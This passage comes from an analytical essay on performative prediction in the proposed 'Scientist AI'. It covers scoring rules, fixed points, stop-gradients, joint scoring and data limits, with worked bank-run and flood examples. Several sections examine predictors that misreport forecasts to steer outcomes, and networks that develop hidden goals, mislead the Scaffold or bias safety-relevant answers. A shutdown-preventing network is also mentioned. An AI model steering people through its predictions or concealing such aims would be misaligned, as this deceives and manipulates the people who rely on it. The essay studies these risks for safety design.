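The two numbers can be very different. With equal weight on every number the Scaffold might publish, the plain answer is again 0.45 for the town and 0.50 for the nervous bank. Under Definition 5.11, the system would publish 0.45 for the town, and the council would do nothing. For the bank, the system would either publish 0.50 or, with a strict enough Guardrail, publish nothing. It would never publish 0.05, the safest fixed point.

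The definitions agree in one situation, when the Predictor is certain that the Scaffold will publish a particular fixed point. Its plain answer is then the probability that results from publishing that number, which is the number itself. This requires the designers to settle the selection rule in advance and the Predictor to work out which number the rule will select. It doesn't work for the town, which has no fixed point. If the Predictor were certain that the Scaffold would publish 0.49, its plain answer would be 0.80, and under Definition 5.11 the system would publish 0.80 instead.

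The theorem's proof still holds despite the mismatch, because its algebra works for any definition of "dangerous". The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, using the share of Predictors that are dangerous at the start of training and the most that training could increase that share. But the definition determines which Predictors count as dangerous, so for a Scaffold that selects fixed points, we would have to argue again that dangerous Predictors are rare and assume again that the Bayesian posterior itself is safe behind the Guardrail.

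The obvious repair is to replace the plain answer in Definition 5.11 with the number the Scaffold selects. This would complicate the simpler argument in the paper's appendix that the guarded system approaches the guarded posterior as the Predictor becomes more accurate, because selecting fixed points can turn a tiny error into a large one. If a response function just touches the diagonal at 0.2 and next meets it at 0.9, overestimating the curve by 0.001 can remove the lower fixed point and move the Scaffold's choice to 0.9. To repair the argument, one would need to rule out such cases or have the Scaffold withhold its answer whenever a small error could change which fixed points exist.

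## Whether modelling its influence gives a predictor reason to steer

The Scientist AI's Predictor has to estimate how people would react to every number the Scaffold might publish. Manipulating those people would require the same knowledge. If a predictor correctly predicts that publishing 0.95 would start a bank run and publishing 0.05 would prevent one, all it lacks for manipulation is a reason to favor one of those outcomes.

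Knowing how to cause something isn't a reason to cause it. A pharmacist knows which doses kill but gains nothing from a customer's death. Customers would be less safe if pharmacists earned a bonus for correctly predicting which of them would die. For a trained network, the training reward plays the role of the bonus, so whether the network has a reason to steer depends largely on whether training ever rewards an answer for its effects.

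### What a predictor gains by changing the outcome

Suppose developers train a predictor by publishing its forecasts and scoring them against what happens, using squared error (the Brier score). For the nervous bank, publishing 0.05 or 0.95 gives an average squared error of 0.0475, and publishing 0.5 gives 0.25, so the calm and panic forecasts score equally well. If panic raised the probability of a run to 0.97 instead of 0.95, publishing 0.97 would give an average error of only 0.0291, and the predictor would score best by starting the run.

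This problem is the subject of work by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They consider an expert, human or AI, who knows the response function and picks the forecast with the best expected score. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and the response function is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

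The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, publishing 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain overstates the probability, but it has the lowest expected penalty of any forecast, 0.054, because the announcement itself raises the probability of a run to 0.946.

Misreporting of this kind is the normal case. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. For the Brier score, a little calculus shows why. As q rises, the expected cost changes at the rate

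2(q − f(q)) + f′(q)(1 − 2q)

where f′(q) is the slope of the response function. The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second comes from the forecast's effect on the event, and it rewards making the event more predictable. If the best forecast lies between 0 and 1, the two terms cancel there, so

q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − ½)

The forecast is off by its distance from one half times the slope of the response function at that forecast. The error is zero where the function is flat, which is why the nervous bank's outer fixed points are exceptions. The coin that Perdomo and colleagues describe has a slope of 0.2. Its best-scoring forecast, 0.667, is 0.167 above one half, so it overstates the chance of heads by 0.2 × 0.167, or 0.033.

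Oesterheld and colleagues prove bounds on the error for a broad class of scoring rules. For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the error is at most half the steepest slope. If the slope's absolute value never exceeds some L below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best-scoring forecast is within L / (2(1 − L)) of it. A predictor with little influence therefore has little to gain from misreporting.

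For yes-or-no questions, developers who know a limit on the slope can also choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose penalty for a given mistake grows exponentially with the forecast probability. They compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and they prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes this uneven. A network trained with such a rule might forecast poorly where the stakes are low.

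Even this rule doesn't make the predictor neutral among fixed points. It gives the highest score to the fixed point with the highest probability, so in the bank example it would reward predicting a panic. Developers could reverse the rule to reward predicting calm, but then they would be training the predictor to prefer an outcome.

With three or more possible outcomes, as in an election with three candidates, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the predictor's influence is small, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

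Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five outcomes, using the Brier score and 1,000 randomly generated linear response functions. They stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the best-scoring forecast was an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 from the fixed point. The errors in the simulation weren't confined to rare cases, though real response functions may look nothing like random linear ones.

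### Removing the credit for changing the world

The rate formula also suggests a remedy, which is to drop the second term during training. Only 2(q − f(q)) then remains, and it is zero only when q = f(q). Treutlein and Hudson analyse this approach in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The stop-gradient holds the probability of the event constant while training adjusts the forecast. They prove that a forecast is then optimal exactly when it is a fixed point.

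For the coin, training with a stop-gradient leads to the correct value, 0.625, instead of 0.667. For the nervous bank, this training favours neither calm nor panic, but the starting point still determines which one happens, as it does with repeated retraining.

Whether a predictor has reason to steer depends largely on credit assignment, which is how a training method determines what to reward an answer for. Suppose developers publish forecasts for a series of banks like the third one, where the probability of a run is 0.1 + 0.8q, and score each forecast against what happens. In the usual method, each update takes the outcome as given and moves the forecast closer to it. Over many updates, this leads to the fixed point, 0.5. In a common form of reinforcement learning, with the same banks and scores, the system tries different forecasts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This rewards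 a forecast for its effect on the outcome as well as for its closeness to the outcome, and leads to 0 or 1.

Developers can avoid the problem more simply by training only on historical records. The network can't influence events that have already happened, so it can't improve its score by changing them.

However, a correct forecast can be harmful. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a predictor with a stop-gradient may still affect the world in its search for a fixed point, and they think the safest predictors would only forecast things they can't influence. The Scientist AI leaves the choice among fixed points to the Scaffold, so that the network's starting point doesn't determine it by accident.

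### Making predictors compete

Publishing a separate forecast for each decision the council could make doesn't fully solve the town's problem. If developers score the predictor on what happens, it can improve its score by giving a false forecast that steers the council away from an option.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. If the predictor gives a single forecast, it scores best by forecasting exactly 70 per cent, which is just too low to trigger extra care. If the unit instead asks for one forecast with extra care and one without, honest forecasts lead to extra care and an expected Brier penalty of 0.16. But if the predictor claims that more than 90 per cent would die with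 extra care, the unit withholds it, and the predictor's accurate forecast of 90 per cent without it has an expected penalty of only 0.09. The false forecast is never scored, because nobody sees what would have happened with extra care.

Othman and Sandholm proved earlier that this problem is general. If a single predictor is scored by a rule that doesn't build in preferences among outcomes, a decision maker can't be sure of always taking the best action. Hudson avoids this by using at least two predictors and scoring each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If both predictors are honest, each scores zero whether or not the patient gets the care, so neither gains from steering the unit.

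Lying together doesn't work either, because each predictor can gain by telling the truth. Suppose both claim that 95 per cent would die with extra care, and the unit acts on the more favourable forecast for each option. If one of them instead gives the honest forecast of 20 per cent, the unit gives the care and 20 per cent die. The honest predictor's expected penalty is 0.16 and the liar's is 0.7225, so the honest one gains 0.5625 and the liar loses the same amount.

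Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this zero-sum scoring scheme, meaning that no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would choose if they knew the truth. Only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. In a toy environment, zero-sum training improved both the predictors' accuracy and the decision maker's results. It also removed manipulation a model had already learned, faster and more fully than just taking away the incentive to manipulate.

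The main proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. A predictor that knows more than its rival gains most when the decision maker chooses the action the rival has misjudged most, so it may again have a reason to steer. A comment on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* raises a similar worry, that competing predictors might try to make the world less predictable. Another suggests including simple decision problems early in training, so that steering never develops. Its author concedes that a model might learn not to steer in situations like those and still steer in others, but thinks this somewhat unlikely.

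The scheme also needs someone to choose the action. It suits the hospital and the town council, but a bank run has no single decision maker whose choice the predictors could inform.

### Training without a stake in the consequences

The Scientist AI's designers don't score the Predictor on what happens after the Scaffold publishes its answers, so the Predictor's loss is the same whether the Scaffold publishes 0.05 or 0.95.

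Requirement 3.36 makes this a rule for the training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the network. The rule covers predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones, so it also forbids training the Predictor to avoid harm. A Predictor rewarded for preventing bank runs could learn to give calming answers whether or not they were true, so Bengio and colleagues leave harm prevention to the Guardrail.

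Bengio and colleagues describe one way to build an objective that meets the rule. One part trains the Predictor's beliefs about the past and about how the world works. Another trains its forecasts of the future, with a stop-gradient that prevents errors in those forecasts from changing the beliefs. If training could lower the loss on forecasts of next week's bank run by making the Predictor believe that depositors panic more easily than the records suggest, the stop-gradient would block that change. They haven't yet worked out whether this construction also satisfies the stricter requirement that follows.

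A ban on explicit rewards might miss subtler ones, so Requirement 5.4 adds a mathematical condition. Imagine a fair coin that somebody will toss next year, and swap heads and tails in every possible future. The past stays the same, and so does the prior probability of everything. Definition 5.1 calls any relabelling of possible worlds with these properties a consequence shuffle and writes it σ. Definition 5.2 then says that a Predictor is consequence-invariant if

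Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle σ and every question for which both versions are in the set that the Predictor answers. In the coin example, it must give heads and tails the same probability. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same loss. A training process is consequence-invariant if shuffling the Predictor before and after an update leaves the probability of that update unchanged.

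An objective with a hidden reward for bringing about heads would break the symmetry, because it would score a Predictor whose answers led to heads above the counterpart whose answers led to tails. The Bayesian posterior preserves the symmetry because it depends only on the data and the prior, and a shuffle changes neither.

But a shuffle has to preserve the probabilities and logic of the whole world, and few interesting events can be swapped under that constraint. No shuffle simply swaps a bank run with a quiet week, because the two differ in probability and in many of their effects. The formal condition therefore barely constrains whether the Predictor favours calm or panic at the nervous bank. To rule out such a preference, the designers have to rely on the ban on explicit rewards and on each question having one correct answer.

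### The number that moves up and down

Bengio and colleagues show what the symmetry can do in Example 5.6, the number that somebody could drive up to 100 by publishing a ¾ chance of moving up at every step, and be right each time. (The printed formula appears to have an inequality the wrong way round, which would make the forecast the probability of moving down, but the symmetry argument holds either way.)

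The shuffle in this example is a mirror. It reverses the random draws and replaces every published forecast q with 1 − q, so that up becomes down and a position of 50 becomes −50. This preserves the prior because Bengio and colleagues assume that every possible published forecast is equally likely beforehand. For a consequence-invariant Predictor, it follows that

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

where z is the current position. Let b(z) = Q(up | z) − ½ be the Predictor's bias towards moving up. Then b(−z) = −b(z), which mathematicians call an odd function, and b(0) = 0. If the Predictor pushes the number up at 50, it must push it down equally hard at −50.

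| How the forecasts steer | Forecast at −50 | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at 50 | Allowed by the mirror symmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 100 from everywhere below it | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Away from 0, towards 100 or −100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Back towards 0 from both sides | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes |

A Predictor that follows the second row steers, but it can't favour either target. A number that starts at 0 is equally likely to end up near 100 or −100.

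Bengio and colleagues themselves point out the limitation in the third row. Holding the number near 0 is also odd, so the mirror doesn't rule it out. In general, a symmetry can't protect against a target that it leaves unchanged. Many of the outcomes people worry about could be like this, since a network preventing its own shutdown, for instance, has no obvious mirror image.

More symmetries give more protection. In Example 5.7, the number moves around a circle, and a random draw after deployment sets its starting position, so every position is equally likely. Rotating the circle is then a shuffle. If the circle has twelve positions, like a clock, a consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same forecast at all twelve, so it can push the number clockwise but can't stop it at three o'clock. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many such counterparts of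 an outcome the Predictor's questions can describe. They don't work out how many there are for realistic harms.

The protection also depends on the prior. Suppose the designers' prior assigned probability 1 to the published forecasts following the first row of the table. The mirror would no longer preserve the prior, so it wouldn't count as a shuffle. The posterior would return forecasts that are all correct and drive the number to 100, and it would still be consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote that no definition satisfied by the posterior can avoid this dependence on the prior.

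The paper's two definitions of the published number agree only when the Predictor is certain which fixed point the Scaffold will publish. If the Scaffold's rule steers, a Predictor that is certain of the rule will return honest forecasts that steer. The formal condition then can't detect the steering, so people have to audit the rule to find it.

Requirement 5.4 applies to training, not to the trained Predictor. An imperfect network will make lopsided errors and almost certainly won't be consequence-invariant. If training starts from a symmetric distribution, it is as likely to produce a Predictor that drives the number to 100 as one that drives it to −100. The requirement doesn't make either kind of Predictor rare, so Bengio and colleagues need a separate argument that both are.

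They also concede that the requirement is strong, and that it is hard to test from a system's answers because a tester would first have to find a genuine symmetry that affects the relevant events. How exactly this condition relates to the plain ban on rewards is still an open question. Nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of consequence-invariant training, or an experiment on it, since the paper came out in July 2026.

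### Selection after training

Requirement 3.36 governs a single training process, but developers rarely train only one system. They might train eight, deploy them all, and keep the one whose forecasts score best. No training step rewards any of the eight for the consequences of its forecasts, but selecting among them after deployment does. According to the paper's introduction, deployment outcomes shouldn't shape the choice of future Predictors, but the formal requirement doesn't cover that choice.

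At the third bank, the correct forecast has the worst expected score, so if the eight systems differ only through small random errors, the winner will tend to be the one whose errors moved depositors furthest towards certainty. Treutlein and Hudson describe a similar loophole in stop-gradients. If developers search over training settings and judge each by its total loss during live use, the search will favour learning methods that change the world to suit their forecasts, even if the original method had a stop-gradient.

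Hudson adds economic competition to the ways steering can arise without a direct reward. Customers buy forecasts from companies with good records, and tournaments rank systems by the accuracy of their live forecasts. A developer can follow Requirement 3.36 perfectly and still lose business to a rival whose forecasts come true partly because people believe them.

How much this weakens the safety case depends on the kind of steering. Bengio and colleagues' theorem limits the probability that one training run produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much despite the Guardrail. If developers pick the best of eight independent runs, the chosen Predictor is at most eight times as likely to be dangerous as one from a single run, because it can be dangerous only if at least one of the eight is. If dangerous Predictors are as rare as the paper argues,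 that increase hardly matters.

The problem is worse if each generation starts from the previous winner, because the theorem compares training with a random starting distribution, and a network that has already been selected isn't a random start. Ten rounds of choosing the best of eight could in principle make a trait about a billion times more common (8 to the power of 10). The theorem's argument from rarity also doesn't cover slight steering towards predictable outcomes, which takes only a few small errors in the right direction and so needn't be rare to begin with.

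Developers can avoid most of this by comparing systems on fixed historical data, on questions that forecasts can't influence, or on forecasts that nobody has read. The specification could easily extend Requirement 3.36 to cover the choice between training runs, but enforcing this would be harder because the people who choose between systems include customers, investors and managers who want to know how the last one performed.

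### Goals that nobody rewarded

Training can also produce behaviour that it never rewarded. A network trained only on past records might learn to report what is true, or it might learn to get the best score it can. The two versions would give identical answers about the past because neither can change it, but their answers would diverge after deployment. In the newspaper's bank example, the first might publish a 0.1 probability of a run, while the second would announce that a run is certain. Hudson lists this as another route to steering, along with networks that search possible answers for the one with the best expected score.

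The Scientist AI's training would make such a goal harder to hide. The Scaffold chooses what to publish, so a Predictor that aimed to cause a panic would have to mislead the Scaffold, for example by answering that low forecasts wouldn't calm depositors. Training includes questions of this kind, and false answers to them increase the loss. The Predictor also has no memory between questions, so it can't keep track of a plan or of its earlier false answers.

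Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious harm would need many such errors that fit together. They give the example of a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users gradually, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If 1 per cent of Predictors with a given loss would make any particular error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

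But errors that come from a single goal aren't independent. If a network has the goal of harming users and can detect the critical messages, that goal explains all 10,000 misjudgements. The relevant probability is then the chance that training produces such a goal, and multiplying 1 per cent by itself 10,000 times doesn't estimate that chance. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

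The objection about unrewarded goals mostly concerns the theorem's limit on how much training can increase the share of dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect that increase to be small because nothing in training favours dangerous Predictors. This is plausible for a network that fails in 10,000 unrelated ways. It is less convincing for a network that already contains a detailed model of scheming people, because it needs to predict them, and might come to use some of the same machinery to produce its own answers. Training could strengthen that machinery because it helps with prediction, without rewarding scheming.

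They accept that this problem is partly unsolved. The Predictor must express its intermediate reasoning as statements people can read, which should expose a plan the network can put into words. But a network could still hold beliefs that never appear in those statements, so it could give coherent explanations while biasing its answers to the questions that matter for safety.

They also propose tests in which researchers would train many Predictors from different random starts, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Researchers could also check whether dangerous Predictors differ from the others in anything visible to the training algorithm, such as the size of its updates. If they do, training could favour them by accident. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, finding none wouldn't prove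 it.

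## Whether the effect of publishing can be learned from data

The bank and town examples specify the response functions, but a real Predictor would have to infer them from a fixed set of records. If it models its answers as interventions, it needs f(q) for every answer q the Scaffold might publish. If it assumes non-publication, it needs f(no forecast). The records may not contain enough information to infer either.

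Suppose a flood agency has issued forecasts for 200 towns by a strict rule, publishing 0.80 for every town with an old dike and 0.05 for every town with a new one. Nobody recorded how the councils responded.

| Towns | Forecast | Towns damaged | Damaged after a forecast of 0.05, if warnings work | Damaged after a forecast of 0.05, if warnings do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with old dikes | 0.80 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
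| 100 with new dikes | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Perhaps the warnings led councils to reinforce the old dikes, which saved 70 towns. Or perhaps old dikes are stronger than the agency thinks, and the warnings changed nothing. Both explanations predict the same records, so a thousand more towns under the same rule wouldn't distinguish them. Records from an old-dike town that received a low forecast would help, but there is no such town.

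The Scientist AI would return a number anyway. Since the records fit both explanations equally well, they leave the prior odds between them unchanged. Suppose an old-dike town has received a forecast of 0.05. If the prior assigns 0.6 to the explanation in which warnings work, the Predictor should estimate the town's risk as 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.52. If the prior assigns it 0.2, the estimate is 0.24. Each estimate is the correct posterior for its prior, and honest in the designers' sense, but the data have contributed very little to it.

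### Separating a forecast's effect from the reasons for it

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that this problem is general. They want to estimate

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the expected outcome for a case with features x if somebody sets its published forecast to ŷ. For a yes-or-no event, M is the response function of a case with those features. They prove that if the forecast is a deterministic function of the features, and the outcome really does depend on the forecast, then no amount of data can identify M. The proof constructs a rival function that ignores the forecast and calculates the outcome from the features alone. The rival matches M on every record, because each x appears with only one ŷ, and goes wrong as soon as somebody publishes by a different rule.

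They also give three conditions under which the effect can be identified. The simplest is randomness in the forecasts. If similar towns sometimes receive different forecasts by chance, comparing those towns reveals the effect, though only for numbers that the old forecaster had some chance of publishing. Some systems already add random noise to their predictions to protect people's privacy, which would meet this condition.

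Another condition is that the forecast follows a more complicated formula than the outcome would without the forecast's influence. Suppose flood losses would rise in a straight line with river height without that influence, and the forecast includes the square of river height. Any curve in the losses must then come from the forecast. The last condition applies to forecasts that take only a few values, such as "high" and "low". If losses jump at the river height where the forecast switches, and everything else changes smoothly there, the jump is the forecast's effect.

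To test these results, Mendler-Dünner and her coauthors used census records of 195,665 Californians. They kept the real personal details but generated the incomes from a formula in which a published income forecast shifted the income. They then trained a second model to predict incomes, with or without the published forecasts as an input, and tested it on incomes generated under a very different forecaster, one trained on shuffled data.

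When the original forecasts came from a deterministic linear model, using them as an input made the second model worse. It attributed the whole influence of a person's details to the forecast. Adding even a little noise to the forecasts, giving the forecaster squared terms, and rounding its output to four values each fixed this problem, and the second model then did as well as one trained under the new forecaster. With only 5,000 records, however, the second model's errors grew as the new forecasts moved further from the old ones.

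The experiment shows that the conditions work with realistic amounts of data, but it can't show how often real forecasts meet them, because the researchers wrote the forecast's effect into the data. The two conditions that don't need randomness also assume that a forecast shifts the outcome by the same amount in every case. If warnings work, that is false for the towns, since a high forecast would cut the risk by 0.70 behind an old dike and by at most 0.05 behind a new one. Without this assumption, a jump at a cutoff still reveals the effect, but only for cases close to the cutoff.

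Mendler-Dünner and colleagues complain that few datasets record which predictions people received. The Scientist AI's format would help, because it would keep each published forecast with its source and date. The method also needs forecasts that differ between similar cases for reasons unrelated to the cases themselves, as when Rosenthal and Jacobson picked pupils at random. Human forecasters do disagree about similar cases, but often because some of them know more about the case, and that kind of variation can't isolate a forecast's effect. The historical record probably doesn't contain much variation of the kind the method needs.

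### What the Scientist AI could learn from

Bengio and colleagues suggest training the Predictor on do() statements generated from sampled causal graphs. For example, if the agency publishes 0.05, an old-dike town would have a 0.80 chance of damage in a graph where warnings work and a 0.10 chance in a graph where they do nothing. Training on such statements, each correct for its own graph, could teach the Predictor what do() means and keep its answers consistent with its causal beliefs. It would not show which graph is right, so at best the Predictor would arrive at 0.52 more reliably.

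Remark 3.29 also proposes creating small, deliberate cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the dataset, which would supply new information. For instance, researchers might have volunteers play a game in which each player can leave money in a shared bank or withdraw it. Before every round, the researchers would post a randomly chosen forecast of a run. Because the forecasts are random, the records would identify the response function for the game.

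But players in a game may not behave like depositors with their savings at stake. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how far a model can generalise when its predictions affect the people in its sample, the wider population or both. In their worst case, the predictions make themselves true in the sample but false in the population, so a successful pilot would be misleading. They prove limits on the resulting error and find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

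The designers rely on Requirement 3.32 to apply lessons from the game, or from old newspapers, to the Predictor's own answers. It requires every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some variable in the past. For example, depositors who read the Scientist AI's forecast next year must respond through a mechanism that was already at work when other people read other forecasts. This rules out models that assume a new psychology for the Predictor's own readers, and it allows a century of bank runs to be used as evidence.

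But a mechanism can stay the same while its inputs move outside the range of the records. Suppose a council reinforces its dike whenever the published probability, multiplied by the council's trust in the forecaster, reaches 0.4. Its trust in every human forecaster in the records was 0.5, so it acted only on forecasts of 0.8 or more. Its trust in the Scientist AI is 0.8, so it will act on that AI's forecasts of 0.5 or more. But the simpler rule "act at 0.8 or more" fits the records equally well, and a prior that favours short descriptions will give it more weight. The Predictor would then estimate that publishing 0.6 leaves the risk at 0.80, when it actually lowers the risk to 0.10.

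Existing records of forecasters with different reputations would help. People treat a national weather service differently from a newspaper columnist, and a good model could learn how responses vary with a forecaster's record. But a widely trusted machine would differ from all of these forecasters in ways that matter for a bank run. Human analysts usually disagree, which limits how much any of them can influence the public. If every depositor consults the same system, each sees the same number and knows that the others have seen it too. Some may also have software that moves their money automatically. The Predictor's estimates are therefore likely to be weakest for the system's most influential answers. Much of that influence will depend on the system's own public record, which the first dataset can't include.

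### Publishing and withholding at random

Operators could measure the response directly with an experiment on real readers. If they publish randomly chosen numbers, they learn f(q) for the numbers they try. If they withhold some answers at random, as the counterfactual oracle does by erasing them, they learn f(no forecast). Comparing the withheld cases with the published ones also gives the average effect of publishing the Scaffold's usual answers.

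Withholding forecasts gives no information about the effect of numbers that the Scaffold never publishes. If it always publishes 0.05 for the nervous bank, an experiment with erasures would show that a run follows silence 10 per cent of the time and the forecast 5 per cent of the time, but not that publishing 0.95 starts a panic. Adding a little noise to the forecast wouldn't show this either, since the response function is flat around 0.05. Somebody would have to publish alarming numbers about sound banks to find the panic. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention a similar obstacle in lending, where regulators wouldn't let a bank set interest rates at random to see who defaults.

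The number of cases needed depends on the size of the effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a formula for an experiment that assigns yes-or-no predictions at random and compares the outcomes in the two groups. If the event has probability a in one group and b in the other, the number of cases needed in each group is about

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

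where 3.841 is the chi-squared value for significance at the 5 per cent level. The same arithmetic works for a comparison between publishing and silence. The last column below multiplies N by the difference between a and b, which gives the extra events to expect in the group with the higher risk.

| Comparison | Probabilities | Cases per group | Extra events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town: forecast of 0.80 or silence | 0.10 and 0.80 | 4 | 3 |
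| Nervous bank: forecast of 0.05 or silence | 0.05 and 0.10 | 213 | 11 |
| Rare disaster: an answer that doubles the risk, or silence | 0.002 and 0.001 | 11,500 | 12 |

The formula is only approximate for very small groups. It also gives the sample size at which the expected result only just reaches significance, so an experiment of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

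The last row is the most worrying for the Guardrail, which is meant to detect answers that make rare disasters more likely. Nobody could run 11,500 trials of an answer that might help somebody release a toxin. For harms like these, the Guardrail will have to rely on causal reasoning that we can't test with experiments.

Gower-Winter and Krempl say they know of no dataset built to study effects of this kind. They instead used data from an online clothing shop that had placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page at random, and treated the placement as the prediction. In the full data for men's clothing, placement had a small but statistically significant effect on clicks. In random samples of 100,000, they detected it only 52.3 per cent of the time. They also warn that their test can't prove an effect is absent. For example, if a forecast calms the depositors of some banks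 and frightens those of others to the same degree, the effects will cancel out in the average.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues explain why trials on single people can understate a forecast's effect. Suppose a person's outcome depends on their own forecast with strength 0.5 and on their neighbours' average forecast with strength 0.3. Changing one person's forecast reveals only the 0.5, but a new forecasting system changes everyone's forecast, so its effect is 0.8. The gap could be much larger among depositors, since a private warning to one of them hardly threatens the bank, but the same warning to all of them might bring it down. To measure the effect of publishing on bank runs, operators would therefore have to randomise whole banks. Each bank would provide only one trial, and there are far fewer banks than depositors.

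### The price of withholding

The most detailed study of deliberately withholding predictions comes from medicine. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to the women with high scores, which lowers their risk by about 37 per cent. If developers later retrain the score on data from these women, it will underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are.

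Haidar-Wehbe and her coauthors propose withholding the score from a random group, whom doctors treat by ordinary guidelines, and training the next score on that group alone. Training on the women who received a score but no aspirin wouldn't work, because doctors didn't choose at random whom to leave untreated. They also show that data from patients with a score isn't enough, without further information, to determine what the risk would be without one.

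The best size for the group balances the harm to its members against the benefit of a better score for everybody else. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the paper estimates that doctors should withhold the score from 10,271 women, or 2.6 per cent. A second method gives 13,313. Both estimates use synthetic data because the original trial's records aren't public. On the paper's figures, withholding the score from the smaller group would cause perhaps twenty or thirty extra cases, out of about 8,200.

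Withholding a score does this little harm because ordinary care already catches some of the women at risk. The town has no such fallback, so withholding a forecast from a town like it raises the chance of damage by 0.70. A single experiment would need only a few towns, but people's responses change, so operators would have to keep withholding forecasts to keep the estimate current. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that the method can't be used where it is intolerable for even one person to go without a score, and that the score will then get worse for everybody.

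### When almost every case has a forecast

As more people consult the system, cases unaffected by its answers gradually disappear from the data. Suppose that 1,000 banks a year have nervous depositors, and that each bank has a 0.10 chance of a run if no forecast appears.

| Share of banks with a published forecast | Banks without one | Standard error of the estimated 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.013 |
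| 90% | 100 | 0.030 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.095 |

At 99 per cent, the typical error is about as large as the probability itself, even if the remaining ten banks are ordinary. They might instead be the ones too small for anybody to ask about, and their depositors may behave differently.

This problem is more serious than a rule from the medical work suggests. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find that the best number of people to withhold a score from grows with the square root of the population, if the score's squared error is inversely proportional to the size of its training set. If the population grew a hundredfold, the unscored group would grow only tenfold, so its share would shrink while the estimates improved. That works for pregnancies because an expanding service reaches new patients, but the number of banks doesn't grow when more people ask about them.

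The cases that remain unpublished also change. Doctors who have used a score for years may learn what affects it and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are relaxed about this and treat it as one more gradual change that retraining should track. For the Scientist AI, it makes the meaning of f(no forecast) less clear. Depositors who have relied on its forecasts for a decade might be alarmed by a missing one, or might have forgotten how to judge a bank for themselves. The dataset would still hold records from before the system existed, but those describe people who had never depended on it.

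More published cases should at least improve the estimates of f(q), but the Scaffold's predictability limits the gain. If an audited rule always picks the safest fixed point, banks of the same kind always receive the same number, and the Scaffold becomes the deterministic forecaster described in the impossibility proof. Rounding the answers to eight binary digits makes them discrete, but steps of 1/256 are too small to produce a visible jump in the outcomes. The designers could add randomness to the rule and audit its odds. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for estimates made while predictions are influencing their targets. These intervals would help operators judge how much randomness they need.

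The Guardrail's ordinary decisions could provide some evidence. The Guardrail publishes answers whose estimated effect on harm falls just below its threshold and withholds those just above. Cases on the two sides should be nearly alike except for publication, so comparing what happened next would show the effect of publishing near the threshold, where a small error changes the Guardrail's decision. The comparison would need many such cases, though, and there won't be enough for rare harms.

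For the town, the Predictor can avoid estimating the effect of publication by giving a separate forecast for each decision the council could make. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls the target of these forecasts "forecast-invariant" because, given what readers do, the choice of forecast doesn't change the probability of the outcome. In symbols, P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), where F is the forecast, A is what its readers do and Y is the outcome.

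Forecasts of this kind are also easier to learn. To estimate the risk behind a reinforced dike, the Predictor can use records of every dike that anybody has reinforced, including those of councils that never saw a forecast. It has to account for councils tending to reinforce the weakest dikes first, which is an ordinary problem of causal inference. These records also don't become scarce as more people use the system.

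That shortcut isn't available for a bank run, so the Predictor still needs to know how depositors respond to the forecast. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues urge developers to plan, before releasing a score, how they will update it. For the Scientist AI, that would mean choosing which banks go without forecasts while some depositors have still never relied on one.

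## Whether a predictor can consistently model its own answers

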